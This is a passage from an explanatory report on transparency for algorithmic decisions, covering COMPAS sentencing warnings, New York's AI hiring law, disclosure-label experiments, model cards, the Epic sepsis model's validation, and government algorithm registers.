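A warning attached to a score is supposed to do more than this. The best-known test of the idea is the Wisconsin criminal case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its ten-point scales. The judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He gave Loomis two sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

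Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected the argument. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, and the court reasoned that he could correct those and argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may a score be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and any report with COMPAS scores must set out these limits and five warnings:

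- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
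- Northpointe developed the program for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A judge could act on the last warning by leaving the score out. The others are harder to use. Suppose a defendant scores 8 out of 10. The judge learns that the number may be wrong, but not whether the real risk is likely to be higher or lower, or by how much. If the defendant is Black, the judge cannot take off a point or two, because the sentence would then depend on his race. The judge can only give the score less weight, and the warnings offer no guidance on how much less.

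The court had more specific findings available, which its opinion cites. A 2010 California study used a common measure of prediction on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scale for general reoffending reached 0.70, the conventional standard, but the scale for violence fell short. The news organisation ProPublica analysed defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, it found that COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the court said it was in no position to evaluate the research. A warning with figures like these would still have given judges an idea of how serious the problem might be. The court did say that the warnings should be updated as new data became available.

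Loomis's own case gives little reason to think that warnings work. His report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he refused probation. At a later hearing the judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. The judge may well have been right, but Loomis had no way to test his claim.

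### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated the use of automated tools in hiring and promotion. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), an employer that uses such a tool to screen people for a job in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Fines start at $500.

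The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. A candidate who finds the summary learns more than she would from a notice alone, but the audit does not examine age, disability, or whether the people selected turn out to be good at the job.

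Most candidates will not find a notice. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. It applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups therefore has an incentive to conclude that its tool does not meet that test.

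A missing notice proves little when few employers comply. Suppose 60 of 100 employers use a tool that the law covers, but only 6 of them post a notice. Of the 94 employers without a notice, 54, or 57 percent, use a tool. A candidate who finds no notice should therefore lower her estimate that the employer uses a tool only from 60 percent to 57. If 54 of the 60 had posted notices, a missing notice would be fairly good evidence that an employer didn't use a tool, because only 6 of the remaining 46 employers, or 13 percent, would be using one. The strength of this evidence depends on how many organisations comply, which the candidate usually doesn't know.

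In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to Langley.

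The department relied heavily on complaints, and it received two in two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on an IT firm's blog, reports that the auditors made twelve test calls to see where complaints would go, and only three reached the right place. Fixing the hotline would not have been enough, because candidates who never receive a notice seldom know that they have something to complain about. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

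### Disclosure and trust

Employers may have another reason not to disclose their use of AI, since people who admit to using it lose trust. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments in which participants read about someone doing a task, and the researchers varied whether that person disclosed using AI. In one experiment, students who read that a professor used AI for grading trusted the professor 16 percent less than students who read no disclosure. Trust fell by 18 percent among investors judging a firm and by 20 percent among clients judging a graphic designer. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust also fell, though by less, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

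Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a sense that using AI is not the proper way to do such work. They call this a loss of legitimacy, meaning social acceptance rather than a lawful basis or proper authority. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. So an organisation does better to disclose only if it expects to be found out. Where enforcement is as weak as New York's, organisations will often judge discovery unlikely and stay silent.

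These results apply to automated decisions better than most research on labels does, because grading is a decision about a person. But the participants judged short descriptions, and a student who has actually failed a course might react more strongly, or might care only about the grade. The experiments also did not tell participants how good the AI's work was, so the disclosure lowered trust without any evidence of mistakes.

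### Labels on messages, news and pictures

Most other experiments concern only content, and their results depend on what the researchers measured. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

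Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on social media posts with 7,579 Americans. All the labels reduced belief in the posts' claims, but those that only said AI had made the content had little effect on how likely people were to engage with the posts.

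The difference may arise because readers can judge an argument for paying athletes on its merits but have to trust the source of a headline about something they didn't see. If so, a label matters most when readers have the least other information, and that is also when it is most likely to make them doubt something true.

People who believe a warning label may still be influenced by what they saw. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants deepfake videos in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. Many participants who had been warned, and who believed the warning, still relied on the video when they judged whether the person was guilty. Judges who read a warning about a risk score similarly have to discount a number they have already seen. This suggests that warnings could fail in court for the same reason, but the comparison is limited because a risk score,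 unlike a deepfake, may be partly right.

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled items. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), by Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged claims paired with human-made or AI-generated pictures. Labels on the AI-generated pictures made false claims less credible, as intended, but had the same effect on true claims. When labels were in use, participants found false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures more credible than they did without labels.

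Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found the same side effect with fact-checkers' warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Without any warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of those and 36.2 percent of the false headlines without warnings. Similarly, once some employers post notices that they use AI, job applicants could assume that a person reads every application at the others. None of these experiments tested whether applicants would assume this, but in New York they would often be wrong.

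## Test results, model documentation and quality labels

People who learn that software took part in a decision may want to know how often the software is wrong. A single accuracy figure, like the 81.5 percent in Ruth's case, is not enough to answer that question.

### What a statement about reliability must contain

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent. Its software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims for investigation and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

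| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The software correctly classifies 180 fraudulent claims and 8,820 honest ones, so the agency can truthfully call it 90 percent accurate, although software that never flagged anyone would be 98 percent accurate. Only 180 of the 1,160 people the agency's software flags, or about 16 percent, committed fraud. The other 980 are honest claimants who may have to wait for their money during an investigation. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces hundreds of false flags.

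The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, depends on how common fraud is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same software with the same error rates would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 800 honest ones, and 69 percent of its flags would be correct. An agency could get a figure like this by testing the software only on claims that already looked suspicious. Its report therefore needs to give both error rates, the source of the test cases and the number that were fraudulent. It should also define the task, because if the testers counted every overpayment as fraud, the software may mainly be good at finding people who filled in a form wrongly.

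Some systems give a probability instead of a flag. Such a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes, so that about 70 percent of the claims given a 70 percent risk turn out to be fraudulent. An official who weighs the score against other evidence needs to know whether the system is well calibrated, because an overconfident one may give a 70 percent risk to a group of claims of which only 40 percent are fraudulent. But a well-calibrated system is not necessarily useful. If 2 percent of all claims are fraudulent, software that gives every claim a 2 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish fraudulent claims from legitimate ones.

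The AUC is the usual measure of how well a system tells cases apart, and the COMPAS scale for general reoffending reached 0.70. For a system that detects fraud, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Because it doesn't account for how common fraud is, it cannot show how many flags will be false. *Transforming sepsis management*, an article on AI in hospital care, therefore recommends also reporting the share of cases caught and the share of alerts that are correct, at thresholds that suit clinical practice.

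Overall error rates can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the honest claimants are self-employed, and the software flags 300 of them because their incomes are irregular. The error rate is then 30 percent for the self-employed and under 8 percent for other honest claimants, while the overall rate is still 10 percent.

A system can also look fair on one measure and unfair on another. ProPublica had criticised COMPAS for its errors among people who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both claims can be true. Suppose 500 people in one group of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and 200 in another group of the same size. In each group, a system flags 70 percent of the future reoffenders, and 70 percent of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags 150 people in the first group, or 30 percent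 of those who would not reoffend, and 60 in the second, or 7.5 percent. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect system cannot equalise all of these figures when the groups reoffend at different rates. A supplier that reports only one figure can choose the most flattering, so a report should give several for each group.

The report also needs a date. Results from 2023 may no longer hold if the agency has since changed its application form or its rules on who qualifies.

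### Model cards and device summaries

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a standard document for reporting a model's test results. It covers the model's intended uses, its training and test data, its known limits, and its error rates for different groups and combinations of groups. Researchers have since used the format for the explanation cards proposed under the AI Act.

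Developers fill in the model cards for their own models, and usually nobody else checks them. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most cards described the training, but fewer than one in five had a completed section on evaluation or on limitations. Many of these models are experiments that no bank or welfare agency would use, so the figure is weak evidence about high-stakes systems. But the public rarely gets any card for a commercial credit or hiring model. If a firm builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose language model, the language model's card won't show how often the tool rejects suitable applicants.

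Medical devices get more scrutiny. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the manufacturer's evidence before it clears a device, and it publishes a summary that the manufacturer usually writes. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) read the public documents for 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, they found only retrospective studies, which test the software on old records instead of following patients as they arrive. The documents for 93 devices did not report evaluation at more than one site, and those for 59 did not give the number of patients tested. Only 17 devices had documents that mentioned results for demographic subgroups. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) later found that only 3.6 percent of the summaries for 692 devices reported the tested patients' race or ethnicity.

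The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, so a thin summary does not prove that the manufacturer tested the device badly. But a hospital that has only the summary cannot tell whether the device would work on its patients, and a patient cannot tell whether it would work on people like them.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a developer's accuracy figures not holding up in outside tests is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of all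 patients but missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis. About one in eight alerts was correct. Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the outside tests, so at worst the model did slightly worse than chance.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some of its correct predictions probably came too late to help anyone.

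Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model was trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on local data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. It outperformed the first version at every site, and the researchers found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

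Even so, most of its alerts are false. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. This is partly because sepsis is rare, as fraud was in the benefits example. The AUC was highest at MetroHealth in Cleveland, at 0.92, but only 1.8 percent of patients in its analysis had sepsis, and 20 percent of flagged patients had it. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85, but 6.4 percent of its patients had sepsis, and so did 26 percent of those flagged.

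The 60 percent figure also excludes some patients. The model gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model caught about 42 percent of cases.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, so these results may not apply to a hospital that skips that step. The researchers also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 95 organisations running 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

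### US disclosure rules for clinical tools

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required suppliers of certified health record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they offer, including who built it and who paid for it, its intended patients, its training data, its performance, and plans for monitoring it. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Certifiers check whether users can get this information but do not repeat the supplier's tests. The information is for hospitals and their staff, and patients do not automatically receive it.

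The model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026, when a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 takes effect, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The rule also ends suppliers' duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the information current (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC, the health technology office that runs the programme, had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It eventually dropped only 14, but kept its plan to abolish the model cards.

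According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that complying with the rule discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already covered the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public commenters opposed the change, and some replied that the cards were mainly for the committees that choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software.

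The commenters have the better argument. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study how a supplier tested its model, but a purchasing committee does. The committee could have used such a card to ask how Epic defined sepsis. The FDA does not review many of these tools as medical devices, so its rules won't cover them all. A hospital can still demand the same 31 items in its contract, although a small hospital may have little power to insist.

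### Selective reporting and changed conditions

Voluntary disclosure often gives buyers an incomplete picture of a model's quality. In theory, if buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, the best developer will publish its results, the second best will follow so that buyers do not mistake it for a worse one, and eventually only the worst will stay silent. In practice, as Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, sellers may choose what to disclose, bury bad news or make their products harder to compare. For example, a developer could test a model at ten hospitals and publish only the three best results. It would not have falsified anything, but buyers would expect too much from the model.

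Mandatory reporting makes bad results harder to hide, but it can also change how people try to improve their results. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards gave some US health providers a reason to select their patients. A provider can improve its figures by avoiding the sickest people, without improving its care.

Even a complete report describes test conditions that can change. Fraud may become more or less common, or applicants may learn which answers attract attention. In the sepsis study, the score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital could not just copy another's threshold. The software can also affect the records used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and researchers used those orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues warn that this could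 have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version.

Records from daily use can show what a developer's figures leave out. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing software that assesses requests for treatment. In Texas the software approved 62 percent of requests, and human review raised the share to 84 percent, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. These may not have been mistakes by the software, since its designers may have intended it to pass doubtful requests to a person. Nonalgorithmic reports that the public learned how much the review changed only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the test.

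### Short labels

Most people will never read a model card, so some researchers have tried to condense test results into labels like those on food or household appliances. Manufacturers fill in the EU energy label for fridges themselves, and national authorities check them. The label works fairly well because fridges do much the same job in every kitchen and their makers follow a standard test. A lending model, however, may work well for salaried employees in one country and badly for self-employed people in another.

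Researchers at Germany's Lamarr Institute designed a label for AI models that resembles the energy label, with ratings for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and energy efficiency. They filled in the prototype labels themselves, without outside verification, and showed them to 16 people, including developers, users and interested non-experts. Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* reports that participants liked the clear layout, but some misunderstood the word "robustness", the weighting of the ratings and the overall score. If an overall grade combines accuracy with energy use, a model that makes many mistakes could get a good grade by using little electricity.

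A simpler label can help people choose. Erlei and colleagues gave participants decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. In each of ten rounds, participants could decide for themselves or pass the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Seeing each system's accuracy made them much better at avoiding the bad ones. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when most systems were bad.

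Some participants also saw a data quality rating, which indicated how well a system would handle new cases. They avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. Their results were about 20 percent worse than if they had delegated everything. People may therefore need only a few figures, provided those figures are relevant and true. The researchers guaranteed that the figures in the experiment were true, which no label in a real market can do by itself. The participants could also choose among ten systems, while an applicant for a public benefit has to accept whichever one the agency uses.

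### Certification seals

A seal is even easier for readers to use, because they only have to trust whoever awarded it. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, awards a Digital Trust Label to services that pass an independent audit against a list of criteria. The company supplies the evidence and the auditor checks it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about this label and surveyed 302 others chosen to represent the Swiss population. They asked how much people trusted AI in various situations and how willing they were to use it, before and after showing them the label. Both measures rose significantly, and more so in high-stakes cases like medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval than in low-stakes ones like music recommendations.

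At the time, the label had 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The "reliability" criteria included keeping the service running without interruption, which is different from making correct decisions. A lender's service could run without interruption while its model often refused people who would repay. One interviewee noticed this gap and suggested adding a criterion for accuracy, such as the AI having been right 99 percent of the time. Another admitted that she often didn't read such information. The label raised people's trust in automated medical diagnosis, even though it was not designed to measure how often a diagnosis is correct.

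High-risk AI systems in the EU will carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods. For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including credit scoring, the provider will assess its own compliance and attach the mark without an outside auditor. A CE mark on the model Ruth's bank uses would therefore not be an independent finding that the model works.

### The case for independent certification

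The argument for independent certification is still strong. Ruth could not work out the error rates of the bank's model from the one decision she sees, even if she were a statistician with a copy of the model. An auditor with access to thousands of the bank's records could measure those rates once for everybody, without publishing trade secrets or other customers' data. People already rely on such certification when they take medicine or board an aircraft.

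Bran Knowles and John Richards (2021) argue that public trust in AI has to rest on institutions that set and enforce rules, with documentation that outside auditors can check. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) presents certification labels as an alternative to explanations but warns that more trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. Some philosophers go further and argue that good testing can make explanations unnecessary.

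Evidence from restaurants offers some support for certification. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. But a lending model is harder to inspect than a kitchen, where an inspector can see the dirt. An auditor cannot count the model's wrongful refusals unless the bank has lent to some people it would normally refuse.

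Certification also needs a certifier people trust. Half of those interviewed about the Lamarr label doubted that possible issuers would be objective, and nobody could name a clear authority to issue it. Independence alone would not be enough either. New York's hiring law requires independent audits, but no tool can fail them. For a seal to be good evidence of reliability, the certifier would have to set maximum error rates for a particular use, test the system again after significant changes, and withdraw the seal if it failed.

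## Public registers of government algorithms

Test results and seals only help people who already know that a system exists. Others can consult an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems that an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 there were 69 active registers and similar databases worldwide (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*). Most cover public bodies, so Ruth would not find her bank's model on one.

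### Which tools UK departments must list

The UK's register uses a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in November 2021. Using it was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to agencies that serve or routinely deal with the public. Local councils may file records but don't have to. Police forces don't have to either, because policing is operationally independent of the government, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request explains.

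A department must publish a record if a tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. The duty begins when the tool reaches the pilot stage. A score that helps an official decide who is eligible for a benefit counts as a significant influence, even though the official makes the final decision. A program that transcribes old handwritten documents for an archive needs no record, but the same program may need one if a department uses it on handwritten application forms, because it could disadvantage applicants with unusual handwriting.

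Unlike the AI Act, the standard also covers tools that only apply fixed rules. These tools make up about a tenth of the register, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

### What a record contains

Each record has a short overview for general readers and a second part that covers how the tool works, its data, its effects and its risks. The government published only the overview in the pilot phase but now publishes both.

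Departments may leave out anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. The policy suggests that they imagine somebody has requested the complete internal record. If the department would black out a passage, it should remove the passage or make it vaguer, for instance by giving the type of data instead of each source. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it should publish nothing. The policy warns departments against citing commercial secrecy too freely, since suppliers who sell to the government should expect this much openness.

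When a department withholds a whole field, the policy recommends marking it as exempt and giving a reason, so that readers can tell the omission was deliberate. But a department that only makes its answer vaguer doesn't have to mark it, and readers may not notice that anything is missing.

### A slow start

By May 2025, fifteen months after the standard became compulsory, the register held 59 records. Public bodies had added 53 of them in the previous year, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government had phased in the requirement, starting with the largest departments, and each had to search its own operations for qualifying tools. The tools on the register vary widely in importance. One record covers a tool that issues energy bill rebates to poorer households without requiring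 them to apply, and another covers the supercomputer used for the weather forecast.

Departments then promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every qualifying tool they had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that they met the target and puts the total at 125. The latest count, 133, comes from data that Das and Guha collected in the summer of 2026 for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026).

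The register can meet its target and still be incomplete, because departments decided for themselves which tools qualified. Das and Guha compared it with Public Sector Tech Watch, a database of government technology across Europe, and could match only six of the 135 UK systems listed there. Some of the others may fall outside the register's scope, and the researchers may have missed matches where the two sources used different names. A missing record, like a missing notice under New York's hiring law, proves little, because the tool may be exempt or secret, or the department may not have reported it.

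### The record of a police risk tool

In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police volunteered a record for DARAT, a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. Pi and colleagues found that the record sets out the tool's purpose, its data sources and 46 risk factors. It contains no impact assessment, though the police wrote that they would provide one before deployment. By 2025 they had not updated the record, and Pi and colleagues could learn only from other sources that the police had put the project on hold.

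A person who has reported a violent partner would learn from this record that the police planned to use software, but not whether an officer used it in her case. The tool's listed status is also out of date. The 46 factors give her only a global explanation of how the tool grades risk. The record cannot show how reliable the tool is in real use, because the police filed it before deployment. The missing impact assessment would have helped her judge the tool's legitimacy, since it should show whether the police had considered how the tool might harm people. The record therefore only partly answers the first two questions, and only for the tool in general.

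### Who checks the records and who reads them

A senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate and current. Nobody outside the organisation checks them, and it faces no penalty if a record is wrong or missing. In 2022 a House of Lords committee called for regular reviews and some form of penalty.

In China, by contrast, companies must register public-facing AI services before launch and send regulators detailed security assessments of their own systems. Regulators can block a service that fails. Pi and colleagues report that the public gets only brief summaries, released in batches as downloadable Word documents. British readers get much more information but no official assurance that it is correct.

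Few members of the public are likely to read these registers. Participants in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a BritainThinks study for the British government, wanted the information to be available online but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. BritainThinks concluded that publication alone was unlikely to have much effect on public knowledge or trust.

The Government Digital Service lists among its achievements for March 2026 an evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. The entry gives no findings, and the government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for those months does not mention the evaluation. According to the entry, officials analysed the published records. That could show whether the records are clear and complete, but to find out whether they change readers' understanding or trust, officials would have to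 ask those readers.

### Questions never asked and answers left blank

Das and Guha's comparison shows how the British register differs from others. They gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries from national registers and two international collections. Each source has its own form, so they matched the questions to 23 common fields. For example, a question about whether a decision requires human review and one about whether a human can intervene both went into a single field on human involvement. For each field, they recorded whether a source's form covered it and, if so, how many of that source's records contained an answer.

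A register entry may not mention appeals because the form has no question about them or because the agency skipped the question. A reader cannot tell which. The government has to change the form in the first case, and somebody has to make the agency answer in the second. The reader cannot conclude in either case that no appeal is possible.

All 16 sources gave the system's name and the organisation responsible, and 14 included a description. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals. Two sources had fields for risks (the Netherlands and the United States), two for the legal basis (France and the Netherlands) and two for external evaluation (France and the United States). These figures probably understate what the UK asks for, because its full template has a field for appeals, and Pi and colleagues found information on risks in its records. Even so, the fields most often missing are those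 a person would need to judge whether using a system is legitimate.

Longer forms also produce more blanks. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in an average of only 55 percent of those that applied. Argentina's register covered five fields and Singapore's eight, and their records were complete, so a register can have a perfect completion rate and still disclose very little.

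Australia publishes less about individual systems. Its federal agencies issue transparency statements that describe their general approach to AI. Only members can open the government's library of use cases, so Das and Guha had to leave it out of their study.

### Canada's 409 systems

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. It lists 409 systems at 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that 86 percent of the systems are for internal use. Some of these may still affect the public, since officials can use internal tools to make decisions about people. The border agency's name-search software, for example, helps flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data. About a quarter of all entries do not specify what data the system uses.

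The entries describe the software's capabilities in much more detail than the work of the people who use it. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the results or what they do when the software is wrong. The entry for one tool, which verifies identity documents by analysing images of them, emphasises its speed and reliability. The tool could reject a genuine document because of a poor photograph, but the entry does not explain how an official would correct the mistake. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability".

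### Three releases of the US inventory

US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611. The number of fields rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36. The inventories have no permanent identification numbers for systems, so the researchers had to match entries by title, description and agency, and they linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025.

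In 2024, agencies had to say whether a use could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The 2025 form replaced the rights and safety labels with a single "high-impact" category, and agencies had to answer questions about monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses already in operation. Of the 272 uses linked across the two years that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were not classified as high-impact in 2025. Agencies had to justify the change in writing for 16 of them. The other 28 were labelled simply "not high-impact", which required no justification, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of those.

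The written justifications were often no more informative. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 entries that needed a justification. The department also listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice in 2025. One of its offices classed the tool as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Some information disappeared between releases. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed that a score it uses in planning care took account of patients' race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the question about these characteristics blank, although nothing in the inventory suggests that the score had changed. A patient who reads only the latest release would not know that race had been a factor. The department did complete its answers on risk management for most of its high-impact uses after an April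 2026 deadline.

### Ethics theatre or a starting point?

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argue that registers can create a false sense of oversight, which they call "ethics theater". The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers they studied listed mostly uncontroversial city software and omitted sensitive uses such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Dutch research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, summarised by Peljto and colleagues, gives this criticism some support. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Oversight bodies and campaign groups told her the information was of limited use. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will have a similar gap, because it will list systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public.

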